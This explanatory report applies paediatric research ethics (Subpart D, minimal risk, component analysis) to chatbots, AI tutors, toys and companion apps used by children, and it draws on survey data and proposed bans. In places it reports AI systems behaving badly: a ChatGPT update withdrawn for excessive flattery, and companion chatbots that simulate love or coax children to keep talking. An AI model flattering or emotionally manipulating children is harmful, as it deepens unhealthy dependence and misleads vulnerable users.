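# What standards should govern AI systems that interact directly with children

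## How research ethics protects children, and how children use chatbots

Child-facing AI is a loose name for the chatbots, tutoring programs and talking toys that hold conversations with people under 18. Most of them run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fitting replies. Companies designed most of the popular systems with adults in mind. Lawmakers, paediatricians, parents and the companies that make or run the systems disagree about what standards they should meet. Medicine has older answers to a similar question, which doctors, lawyers and philosophers worked out for children who take part in research.

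An adult who joins a drug trial gives informed consent, which means deciding after a doctor has explained the risks. A child cannot do this, because the law does not recognise the decision and a 5-year-old will not follow the explanation. But keeping children out of research does not protect them from risk, because doctors still treat them with drugs that were never tested on children. For much of the twentieth century drug companies came close to excluding children altogether. In the 1950s newborns died of chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that doctors gave in doses worked out from older patients and that a newborn's liver cannot clear. In 1968 the paediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans" because so many drug labels disclaimed any use in them. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway, in effect experimenting on children without recording the results.

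### How the US rules arose

The hepatitis studies at Willowbrook, a New York State institution for children with intellectual disabilities, did more than any other case to discredit the old way of doing research. For about fifteen years from 1956, the paediatrician Saul Krugman and colleagues deliberately infected newly admitted children with hepatitis to study the disease and look for a way to prevent it. Krugman argued that nearly every child at Willowbrook caught hepatitis anyway, that the research ward was cleaner and better staffed than the rest, and that the parents had signed consent forms. Critics replied that overcrowding and filth had made hepatitis universal there, and that the signatures meant little. When Willowbrook stopped admitting new children in late 1964 for lack of room, the research ward continued to take them, and for some families it was the only way in.

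Philosophers meanwhile argued about whether a parent's consent could ever justify enrolling a child in research. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, held in 1970 that nobody may enter a child in research that does not help that child, since this uses the child for other people's ends. The Jesuit Richard McCormick answered in 1974 that parents may consent when the risk is small, because the child ought to want to help others at so little risk. In the same year Congress set up a National Commission to draft principles for all research on people, and its 1977 report, *Research Involving Children*, adopted neither position in full. The Commission sorted research by its level of risk and by whether the child might benefit, and it recommended stricter safeguards for research with more risk or less benefit. It also defined minimal risk by the daily lives of healthy children, which rules out Krugman's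 argument that the children would have fallen ill anyway. The federal government made most of these recommendations binding in 1983, but it dropped the word "healthy" from the definition.

### Subpart D, step by step

The federal rules for research on people are in 45 CFR 46, and Subpart D adds protections for children to the general rules in Subpart A. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the current text of Subpart D, which dates from 8 March 1983 and was amended in October 2024. HHS's *Research with Children FAQs* states that a study involving children must meet both subparts. The rules bind research that HHS conducts or funds, and the Food and Drug Administration applies a close copy to trials of drugs and devices. A company that releases a chatbot to children with its own money does not need approval under Subpart D.

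An ethics board, which US law calls an institutional review board, approves the research. It has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. They read the plan before the first child enrols, and they can demand changes or stop a study that goes wrong. Much low-risk research on adults is exempt from this review, but Subpart D removes several of the exemptions for research on children. Researchers can often interview adults without full review, but not children. The exemption for "benign behavioural interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks such as an online game, also covers only adults. Comparisons of ordinary teaching methods in ordinary classrooms stay exempt even when the pupils are children.

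Subpart D relies on four definitions. A child is anyone too young under local law to consent to the procedure in question, so a 16-year-old who may lawfully agree to a treatment alone does not count as a child in a study of that treatment. (Elsewhere in this report, a child is anyone under 18.) Assent is the child's affirmative agreement, and merely failing to object does not count. The drafters called a parent's agreement "permission" because nobody can consent on another person's behalf. Minimal risk, a definition taken from Subpart A, means that harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. People have long disagreed about whose daily life should be the standard.

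Using these, the board works through four categories. In each, it must also find that there are adequate arrangements for seeking the child's assent and the parents' permission.

| Section | Research it covers | What the board must find | Parental permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | Nothing beyond the arrangements for assent and permission | One parent can be enough |
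| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good for the child as the available alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| 46.406 | More than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit, but likely knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | The risk is a minor increase over minimal risk, the experience is close to what such children already go through, and the knowledge is of vital importance | Both parents, with exceptions |
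| 46.407 | Research that fits none of the other categories | The study could help with a serious problem in children's health or welfare; the HHS Secretary then decides, after expert advice and public comment | Both parents, with exceptions |

A vocabulary test belongs under 46.404. A trial of a new leukaemia drug belongs under 46.405, which allows high risk if the child may benefit and has no better option elsewhere. The usual example for 46.406 is an extra bone-marrow sample from a child who already has leukaemia. The sample doesn't benefit that child, but the child knows from experience what the procedure is like, and the result may help others with the disease. Healthy children have no disorder to study, so 46.406 does not cover them. This is why a plan to give a single dose of a stimulant to children with and without attention deficit disorder, and then scan their brains, went to a federal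 expert panel under 46.407 in 2004.

Sections 46.405 and 46.406 apply the test to each "intervention or procedure", so boards assess each component of a study separately. A drug's potential benefit can justify its own side effects, but not an additional biopsy that serves only the researchers.

The rule on parental permission follows the same logic. The board may accept one parent's permission if the risk is minimal or the child may benefit. If the child takes on extra risk for the sake of others, both parents must give permission, unless one has died, is unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child. The board can waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, for example because the parents are abusive, if it substitutes another safeguard.

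The board may approve a study without the children's assent if their capacity is too limited for them to be consulted. It judges this by their ages, maturity and psychological state, either for the whole group or child by child. It may also waive assent when the study offers an important benefit that the child cannot get outside it. A 10-year-old with cancer therefore has no veto over a trial drug that might save her life, while a healthy 10-year-old who does not want to give blood for science can normally refuse. If the children are wards of the state, as many at Willowbrook were, riskier research that offers them no benefit must either relate to their status as wards or take place somewhere most of the children are not wards. Each ward must also have an independent advocate.

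Rules outside the United States are similar but simpler. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki and the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation both allow research that offers a child no direct benefit only if the risk and burden are minimal, so neither has an equivalent of the American "minor increase". Under both, researchers should also respect the dissent of a child who is able to form a view.

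### The systems children talk to

Four kinds of product matter here: general assistants, companion chatbots, AI tutors and AI toys. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes on almost any task a user can describe. A companion chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The best known among adolescents is Character.ai, where users talk with invented or borrowed personalities. The definition depends on what the system can do, not how the vendor advertises it, so a general assistant that remembers a lonely 14-year-old and chats with them every evening may also be a companion chatbot. AI tutors, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, are limited more or less strictly to schoolwork and often reach children through their schools. AI toys are plush animals or small robots with a microphone, speaker and internet connection. A language model on a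 remote server composes a reply to what the child says, and the toy plays it aloud.

These products differ more in how they are set up than in their underlying technology. The most basic part of the setup is training, in which a company adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, first on ordinary text and then on examples and ratings of good replies. The model's general habits come from this stage, including when it refuses a request and how readily it flatters. Retraining is slow and expensive, and it usually changes the model for every user, including adults.

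System instructions are much easier to change, and a vendor can rewrite them in an afternoon. They are plain text that the vendor places before the child's first message, normally out of the child's sight. The vendor might use them to make the model act as a cheerful bear, keep to short sentences and avoid talk of weapons. Filters, which the vendor can rewrite just as quickly, are separate programs that check the child's message or the model's reply and block what they classify as harmful.

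Memory and notifications govern what happens between conversations. A model usually keeps no information about a child from one day to the next. For it to have memory, the vendor must store notes or old transcripts and feed them back in when the child returns, and the vendor can choose to store nothing. Notifications are messages that the vendor's software sends unprompted: an invitation to come back, a reminder to take a break, an AI notice telling the child that the chatbot is a machine, or a parental alert telling a parent that a conversation suggests danger.

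A toy maker or small tutoring firm often rents its model from a larger company. It can write the model's instructions, add filters and decide about memory, but it didn't train the model and may have little influence over the training, even though it is the firm parents know by name.

### Who uses them, and for what

The most recent US figures date from October 2026. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for online safety, surveyed 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 about their free time. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Each of those percentages is probably based on about 130 children and could easily be off by several points,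 but the increase with age is too large to be noise. Weekly use was 26% among children aged 9 to 12 and 47% among adolescents. Only 15% of the younger users and 11% of the adolescent users enjoyed it "a lot".

Figures for free-time use exclude use at school. In an earlier survey of 1,204 children in March 2026, Common Sense Media asked about use of any kind and found higher numbers for the youngest. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, as had 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Some 38% of all the children had used an AI learning tool such as a tutor. Nearly half of the AI users aged 9 to 12 used it on a school computer or tablet, where the school, not a parent, has usually chosen the product.

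The March survey also has the fullest breakdown of what children use AI for. Each share below is the percentage of children who use any form of AI, including search summaries and image generators, who have ever used it for that purpose.

| Purpose | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Schoolwork | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Advice about health or the body | 42% | 60% | 75% |
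| Advice about the future or goals | 36% | 54% | 64% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Children's use of AI for play hardly changes with age, but their use of it for anything like advice rises steadily, most steeply for health. Children who have used AI for something do not necessarily prefer it. When asked whom they would turn to first, 23% of all the children named a chatbot for schoolwork, 12% for questions about health and only 5% for feelings or personal problems.

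Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found that personal use was much less common. It surveyed 1,458 US adolescents between 25 September and 9 October 2025, after an outside ethics board had approved the study. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% used chatbots, including 57% of those aged 13 and 14 and 68% of those aged 15 to 17. In the same two groups, 24% and 31% used them daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 59% of all adolescents, followed by Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. Character.ai was used by 9%, with a share twice as high in households earning under $75,000 a year as in richer ones. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun, compared with 16%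 for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

Estimates of the share of children who bring their troubles to a chatbot range from 12% (Pew) to about a third (Common Sense Media) to most (JED). Some of the gap arises because the percentages have different bases. Common Sense Media found that 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, which is about 32% of all children in its sample. Some may be real growth, since half a year or more separates Pew's survey from the others. But differences in wording probably explain most of the gap. "Emotional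 support" sounds more serious than "discussing your feelings", and JED's question is broad enough to include pupils such as the 17-year-old who told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many. Pew's figure looks like a lower bound, and JED's is too broad to measure companionship.

The same caution applies to a figure that campaigners and legislators often quote. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from July 2025, found that 72% of US adolescents had tried an AI companion and about one in three had used one for social interaction or relationships. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* relays the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi's view that the numbers may be slightly high if respondents counted any chatbot as a companion. Character.ai's 9% in Pew's survey a few months later also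 suggests this, although it covers only one companion product. The one-in-three figure is safer to rely on because it concerns what adolescents do rather than which product they use.

British children report less use. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 56% of those aged 8 to 17 used AI, rising to 66% at 16 and 17, and that 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Ofcom also noticed that many children did not distinguish one AI tool from another, which should lower confidence in survey answers about particular kinds of product. The charity Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) found that using AI for companionship was more common among vulnerable children, defined as those with special educational needs or a condition that requires professional help.

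Some parents don't know that their adolescent uses chatbots. About half of the US parents in Pew's survey thought their adolescent used them, while 64% of adolescents told McClain and colleagues that they did. Even less is known about the youngest children. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026) reports that 88% of 8-year-olds have used a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri. But none of these surveys included anyone under 8, although shops sell AI toys for children as young as 3.

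## Treating a chatbot like an intervention on a child

Researchers who study children playing with an AI toy have to take more precautions than the company that sells it. For *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of children aged 6 to 11, an ethics board approved the procedure, parents gave written consent, and the children gave their assent after an age-appropriate explanation. The researchers told families that anyone could withdraw without penalty. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) included only parents because some of its test prompts touched on sensitive subjects, and it put off involving children until it had safeguards and an approved procedure. Children at home can type the same prompts into a chatbot without anyone having to approve it.

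The case for treating a chatbot like an intervention on a child starts from a mismatch between risk and review. An hour with an AI toy in a university room, with trained adults present, is surely less risky than months alone with it in a bedroom, yet only the hour in the university gets an ethics review. That review exists because a child cannot consent to risk and because the researcher gains from the child's participation. Both reasons also apply to a child using the toy at home, since the child is no better able to consent and the vendor gains too, usually from long and frequent conversations.

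Parental permission alone is not enough. A parent can judge fairly well how a child might get hurt on a trampoline, but cannot inspect a language model and seldom sees the conversations. In research, an ethics board must approve a study before parents decide whether their child can take part. The precautions also increase with the risk, so under the same approach a spelling game would not have to meet the standard for a therapy chatbot. Asking for the child's assent also gives the child a say, which neither the buyer nor the vendor otherwise has to offer.

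Ethicists have applied paediatric research standards outside research before. *Deploying triple artemisinin-based combination therapy (TACT) for malaria treatment in Africa* considers whether doctors should routinely add a third drug to the standard malaria treatment. Where the standard treatment still works, the third drug wouldn't benefit the patient and would be given in the hope of slowing drug resistance for later patients. Most of the patients would be children, so the article uses minimal risk as the limit for the added side effects, even though the treatment would be ordinary care. A vendor that keeps a child's conversations to train its next model imposes a similar burden, because the child loses some privacy so that later users can have a better model.

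### Judging each part separately

A chatbot usually does several things at once, some useful to the child and some only to the vendor. Ethics boards already judge the parts of a mixed study separately. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* explains component analysis, a method Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed for medical research, which applies one test to procedures that may help the participant and another to the rest. A procedure is therapeutic if there is good reason to believe it may directly benefit the participant. A therapeutic procedure passes if experts honestly disagree about which treatment is best (clinical equipoise), if it is consistent with competent care, and if its risk is reasonable for the potential benefit. A procedure that serves only the research passes if the researchers have kept its risk as low as sound science allows and the knowledge is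 worth that risk. When the participants are children, that risk also may not exceed a minor increase over minimal risk.

Boards need the division because every study includes some procedures that do not help the child. Even a trial of a painkiller for children with cancer, an example from *Does benefit justify research with children?*, includes reviews of records or scans that do nothing for the child's care. In 2004 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted the same approach in the National Academies' *Defining, Interpreting, and Applying Concepts of Risk and Benefit in Clinical Research*. The committee warned that risks accumulate, so a board that has approved every part must still consider the total risk. One blood draw is normally minimal risk, but several in a short period may not be. The committee also held that only direct benefits count, so payment, gifts or the pleasure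 of meeting other children with the same illness cannot make up for a risky procedure. By the same reasoning, a vendor could not defend an intrusive use of data by saying that children enjoy the game.

*Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (Wendler, 2006) describes how a review board should assess the risks of a study on children. In Wendler's example, all the children in a trial get the standard malaria treatment and half also get a new drug. The board first sets aside whatever the children would receive anyway, such as the standard drugs. It then compares each remaining part of the trial with the alternatives open to the child, including doing without it. If the new drug looks at least as good as those alternatives, it poses no net risk. Drawing blood only for research doesn't benefit the child, so all of its risk is net risk. Finally, the board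 compares the net risk with the risks that average children face in daily life.

The comparison with alternatives matters just as much for chatbots. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether chatbots do harm or good depends on what would have happened otherwise. Asking a chatbot may leave a child worse off if they would otherwise have asked a patient teacher, but better off if they would have asked nobody.

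### Four functions, graded

Subpart D has no category for chatbots. The grades, permissions and design rules in the table below are inferences from its logic, not rulings by any ethics board or regulator, and a critic could reject two of the steps. The first counts learning or play as a direct benefit, although boards usually have in mind the prevention, diagnosis or treatment of illness. The second drops the category for a minor increase over minimal risk, because that category requires vital knowledge about the child's own disorder, which an ordinary product does not produce. Without that category, the vendor must leave out any part of a chatbot that carries more than minimal risk unless it directly benefits the child who uses it.

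| Function | Risk grade | Benefit claimed | Permission needed | Design rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions tutor | Minimal, for the lessons alone | Better arithmetic | One parent, or the school for classroom use; the child may ask to work on paper | Stay on the subject and leave out whatever does not teach |
| Talking toy | Minimal for short, filtered play; higher for recording | Play and stories | One parent, who knows what the microphone picks up; the child can end the game at any time | Store nothing by default and never coax the child to stay |
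| Romantic or best-friend persona | More than minimal | Company and practice at talking to people | A parent's permission is not enough without independent review | No romance with anyone under 18; warmth only in the service of another purpose |
| Mental-health chatbot | More than minimal | Relief from distress and better ways of coping | Usually one parent, plus the child's assent | Release only under clinical supervision, with a quick route to a person |

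The tutor gets the lowest grade because a muddled explanation or a wrong answer can happen in any maths lesson. Boards already treat ordinary education leniently. For *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), a university's board exempted a field study at a public science event because it was educational, though the researchers still obtained written assent from every child and spoken consent from the accompanying adults. A tutor could similarly require little paperwork while giving children and adults a real chance to say no. The low grade covers only the lesson, so the vendor has to justify each addition separately, such as evening reminders or chats about the child's friendships.

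A talking toy's story about a bear is also minimal risk, provided the filters work. Recording the child is harder to defend, because children may confide in the toy. The children in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* approached such toys as social actors. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker's *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a framework for doctors published in May 2026, cites a study in which 41% of children aged 6 to 10 believed they could trust an AI assistant with a secret. A toy that records may store that secret, a risk that an ordinary stuffed rabbit doesn't pose. The game works without a stored transcript, so storing one brings the child no benefit to offset the risk. Memory is less clear-cut, since a toy that remembers yesterday's game is more fun, and a parent might reasonably switch it on. A 3-year-old cannot give assent in any useful sense, and a board could waive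 that requirement. But a 3-year-old can show dissent by putting the toy down, and the toy should then fall silent.

A chatbot does not need to declare its love for users or tell them it has missed them to provide the benefits that defenders of companion personas claim, which are company for lonely adolescents and conversation practice for shy ones. Radesky and colleagues take nearly the same position based on child development. They argue that rapport should serve a specific goal, such as tutoring or therapy, and never build attachment for its own sake, and that products minors use should contain no sexual content. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* goes further, writing that "Children should not be the consumers of relational AI", meaning AI that pretends to be in a relationship with the user.

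Component analysis supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. Adolescents have long read and written romances, and an interactive story in which two characters fall in love may be no riskier than a novel. The additional risk begins when the chatbot presents itself as being in love with the reader. A best-friend persona could in principle qualify as a direct benefit if its vendor showed that it leaves lonely adolescents at least as well off as alternatives such as a club or a school counsellor. Until then, a parent's permission would not be enough, because Subpart D requires it in addition to the board's findings.

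Mental-health chatbots have the strongest claim to direct benefit, but they also carry the gravest risk, that of missing a child's suicidal intent. In the nearest published argument, *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Psychotherapy Chatbots in Pediatric Care*, Moore, Herington and Tekin (2025) start from the ethics of treating children, not of studying them. They doubt that therapy chatbots will be "better than nothing", for four reasons. The chatbots fail to serve, and may set back, several of children's interests in their mental health. Discussion of the chatbots neglects the other people who support a struggling child. The chatbots obscure who authorises treatment, which undermines the shared decisions that paediatric care relies on. They could also deepen inequalities in access to care.

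They point out that in a clinic, a professional, the parents and the child agree on a treatment together, whereas a child who downloads a therapy app may have started treatment without any adult authorising it. An adolescent who can lawfully consent to counselling on their own would not need a parent's permission, but would still need a responsible clinician.

The claim that a chatbot is "better than nothing" at least makes a relevant comparison, since Wendler's method counts going without the intervention as one of the alternatives. For a child on a long waiting list, going without may be the realistic alternative. But a child without a chatbot often still has a grandmother, a friend or a teacher, and a chatbot that displaces them has to be better than the help they give. Evidence that chatbots meet this standard is scarce. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*,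 a systematic review from September 2026, found only nine studies that met its criteria, on subjects ranging from toothbrushing to anxiety before medical procedures, and reported that the effect on health was inconclusive.

In *AI Therapy Chatbots in Youth With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Ishibashi and Kubota (2026) propose something close to the design rule in the table. They would sort therapy chatbots into risk tiers by intended use and begin with pilots in schools and clinics. The pilots would require informed consent or assent, use nurses as the main supervisors, and establish a route to human help in advance. They would also limit the length and frequency of sessions, because rewards that keep a child with ADHD in the app may do nothing for the condition.

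### How much risk is minimal?

All four grades depend on minimal risk, and ethics boards disagree about what it covers. *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, published by Shah, Whittle and colleagues in 2004, reports a 2002 telephone survey of the chairs of 188 US boards, 84% of those eligible. The chairs graded procedures that might be carried out on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The table gives a selection of their answers. Rows total less than 100% where some chairs answered that they did not know.

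| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Weekly blood draw for six months | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| Electromyography (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
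| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 5% | 23% | 65% |

The single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority of chairs considered minimal risk. The sexual-activity survey is the most relevant to chatbots because it involves no needle or drug, and any harm would be psychological or social. Nearly half the chairs considered it minimal risk, and about a fifth thought it too risky to approve without a direct benefit. Opinions about a chatbot persona that flirts would probably differ at least as much.

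The chairs also disagreed about what counts as a direct benefit. About 60% counted extra psychological counselling unrelated to the research, and 10% counted payment, which federal guidance excludes. The National Academies cautioned that the chairs might have agreed more if they had been reviewing real protocols. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* points out that the drafters left the threshold to each board, so some of the variation is deliberate.

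Wendler, who also worked on the survey, has tried to reduce the disagreement by estimating the risks of daily life. Shah and colleagues estimated that a car trip across town in rush hour carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for a child, the same as the drug study that 59% of chairs would have blocked. They inferred that boards may be stopping research that is no more dangerous than a drive. But their figure looks much too high. The United States records a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven, which puts the risk of a ten-mile trip nearer 1 in 10 million, so the chairs who would have blocked the drug study may have been right.

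A more careful version of the method lists each potential harm of a procedure, estimates its likelihood, and compares that with the likelihood of equally severe harm in a familiar activity, such as a sport. This works for broken bones, which hospitals count, but much less well for chatbots, because nobody has comparable figures for how often children are humiliated, are misled or become too dependent on one friend in ordinary life. For now, most chatbot grades have to rest on judgement. The National Academies asked boards to write down the reasons for each grade, and a vendor could do the same.

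Even with better numbers, someone would have to decide whose daily life sets the baseline. The preamble to the government's original 1981 definition referred to the daily life "of the subjects of the research". On that reading, researchers could expose a child from a violent neighbourhood to more risk than a child from a safe one. The National Academies rejected this reading as unjust and tied the standard to average, healthy children. The choice matters for companion chatbots because they appeal especially to vulnerable children. On the 1981 reading, a vendor could offer a bullied child a riskier persona because that child's days are already bad.

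Using the average child as the baseline creates a different problem, because chatbots are now part of that child's day. If anything common counts as minimal risk, a product can become acceptable just by becoming popular. The National Academies faced a similar problem with spanking. An experimenter who hits a child cannot call the risk minimal just because local schools allow spanking and most adults approve of it.

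The philosopher Ariella Binik has looked for a baseline that avoids both problems. Her *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* argues that neither healthy children nor the research subjects themselves are a suitable baseline. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (Binik, 2017) examines what kind of risk should count. It argues that routine medical examinations are a poor comparison because they are meant to help the child who undergoes them. Wendler has proposed the risks of charitable activities, but infants don't take part in these. The philosopher Terrence Ackerman proposed the risks that parents take for a child's moral education, but good parents differ enormously. John Stuart Mill's father had him learning Greek at 3, and Mill blamed this training for a severe depression at 20.

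Binik prefers the risks of daily life as the baseline because she considers them part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and the ability to pursue a meaningful life. Applied to chatbots, her argument would include the risk of walking to a friend's house in the baseline, but not the risk of a midnight notification from a companion app, however many children receive one.

### A product is not a study

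One objection to applying research rules to chatbots is that a company selling a talking bear isn't doing research, which the federal rules define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Society also lets parents decide whether their children ride horses or play rugby, which are probably more dangerous than any AI maths tutor. On this view, research is a special case that warrants strict rules because the child takes on risk for the benefit of strangers.

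But a child who uses a chatbot may also take on risk for somebody else's good. If a feature benefits only the vendor, the child bears the risk for the company's revenue, which is a weaker justification than medical knowledge. Standards outside research can also be stricter. Wendler points out that in ordinary clinical care any net risk to the patient makes an intervention inappropriate, and that research is the exception in which a little net risk is acceptable. This reply is strong for a therapy chatbot and fairly strong for a tutor that a school requires pupils to use. It is weaker for a toy or a game, because recreational activities such as rugby aren't held to clinical standards.

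Companion chatbots also resemble medical research in that people can mistake their purpose. Research ethicists use the term "therapeutic misconception" for mistaking research for clinical care (Birko and Zawati, 2026, *More than one and less than many*). The family believes the doctor is choosing what is best for their child, when the doctor is also following a protocol meant to help future patients. A 12-year-old who thinks a companion chatbot keeps talking out of affection makes a similar mistake if the vendor designed it to lengthen conversations.

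Vendors also run actual experiments on their users. In an A/B test, the vendor randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and records which group stays longer, pays more or gives better ratings. For a week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of cheerful or gloomy posts in the news feeds of about 689,000 people to see whether the mood of their own posts would change. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company had first tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, so some of those test users may have been adolescents.

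Such tests usually fall outside the federal rules, because the company pays for them itself and wants an answer about its own product. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine called for the rules to cover all privately funded paediatric research, to close part of this gap, as California Healthline's *IOM Report Recommends More Regulation in Pediatric Studies* reported. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) was using a metaphor when he told US senators that young people must not be the targets of "a sweeping experiment in chatbot deployment", since most releases have no control group and often nobody records what happens to the children.

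One reason to review the product itself, and not only experiments on it, is that a vendor could otherwise avoid review by giving an untested version to every child at once. That is more dangerous than an experiment, and nobody learns anything from it. If both versions in an experiment are acceptable for children, comparing them adds little risk, and if one is not, the vendor should not release it with or without a test.

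### A service that keeps changing

An ethics board reviews a plan with fixed procedures, a known number of children and an end date, but a chatbot may have millions of users and its vendor can change it at any time. Regulators of medical software already partly address constant change through predetermined change control plans, which Ishibashi and Kubota recommend for therapy chatbots. Under such a plan, the developer states in advance which updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and keeps the means to reverse them. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (Sezgin and Boch, 2026) also points to change protocols that keep a model's versions traceable, and to monitoring after release.

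Component analysis suggests how to distinguish small changes from large ones. A vendor that rewords a tutor's hints stays within a function that a public agency or hired auditor has already reviewed, but adding memory or a flirtatious voice introduces a new component that would need its own review. Retraining is harder to handle because it can alter many of the model's behaviors at once, so the vendor would have to repeat its safety tests each time. Ishibashi and Kubota acknowledge that their scheme requires capable regulators and may raise costs and slow improvements.

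The number of users is a harder problem. If a feature seriously harms one child in 100,000, a board reviewing a study of 200 children would almost certainly see no case and might well call the risk minimal. Among 10 million children, the same feature would harm about 100. Standards therefore need to limit the total harm as well as the risk to each child. Component analysis is also harder to apply when an intervention reaches whole groups. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* found this difficulty in trials that assign entire clinics or communities to a treatment. If most of a school class confides in companion chatbots, the pupils who do not use them are affected too, and nobody has asked for their assent.

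Researchers can also choose their participants. An injection that poses minimal risk to most children is dangerous for a child with haemophilia, so a trial screens those children out. A companion app accepts whoever signs up, and lonely or depressed children are more likely to sign up than most. Wendler tells boards to assess the risk for every group of children eligible to take part, and to consider excluding any group that faces much higher risk. On an open service every child is eligible, so the vendor must either design for the children most at risk or keep them out.

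## Keeping children away from chatbots that act as friends

Common Sense Media wants nobody under 18 to use a chatbot that acts as a friend or a lover. In April 2025, it and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, which studies technology and mental health, published tests of three companion products and concluded that such products pose an unacceptable risk to children. Since then Common Sense Media has sponsored a bill in California and helped to write a law in New York, and senators of both parties have backed a federal ban.

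Supporters of a ban argue that the danger comes from how the chatbots are designed. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Common Sense Media and its allies wrote that the suicides of two adolescents who had confided in chatbots were "the direct result of design choices". Children form attachments quickly, tend to treat humanlike things as human, and have trouble telling simulated affection from real affection. According to the letter, vendors exploit these traits for profit. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the practice "reckless endangerment of our children" (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026).

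They also place the burden of proof on the vendor. No company has shown that a simulated friendship leaves children better off, so on this view no benefit offsets even a rare death. Component analysis would at least let a vendor bring evidence to an independent reviewer. A supporter of prohibition can answer that no such reviewer exists and that children are already using the products.

The mildest alternative to a ban is a warning. Character.ai reminded users above every chat that everything its characters said was made up, but 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, who killed himself in 2024, still fell in love with one. A warning only corrects a false belief, and people can become attached without one, just as readers cry over characters they know are fictional. Still, a single case can't prove that warnings never help. New York's first law on AI companions, passed in 2025, relies largely on notices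 that the user is talking to an AI and on procedures for suicidal users. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media told Pluribus News that the law was "an essential first step" and that more had to follow. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants "bright-line rules" against what he calls fake empathy, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

### Three kinds of ban

People who talk about banning chatbots for children may mean very different things. Hardly anyone proposes keeping every child away from every chatbot. The closest proposal is a New York bill, described in Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026), that would ban the sale of toys containing chatbots for five years.

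| What the ban removes | Nearest example | What a 15-year-old could still use |
|---|---|---|
| All chatbots | The proposed toy moratorium, for one type of product | No chatbot |
| Companion products | The federal GUARD Act | A general assistant, if it doesn't count as a companion |
| Companion-like features in any chatbot | New York's S9051B | Most chatbots, in a version that does not act as a friend |

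A ban on companion products is easy to explain, but it is hard to limit to those products because a general assistant can also act as a companion. Common Sense Media made this point in its California letter, and it is the best reason to regulate features instead.

### California's vetoed bill

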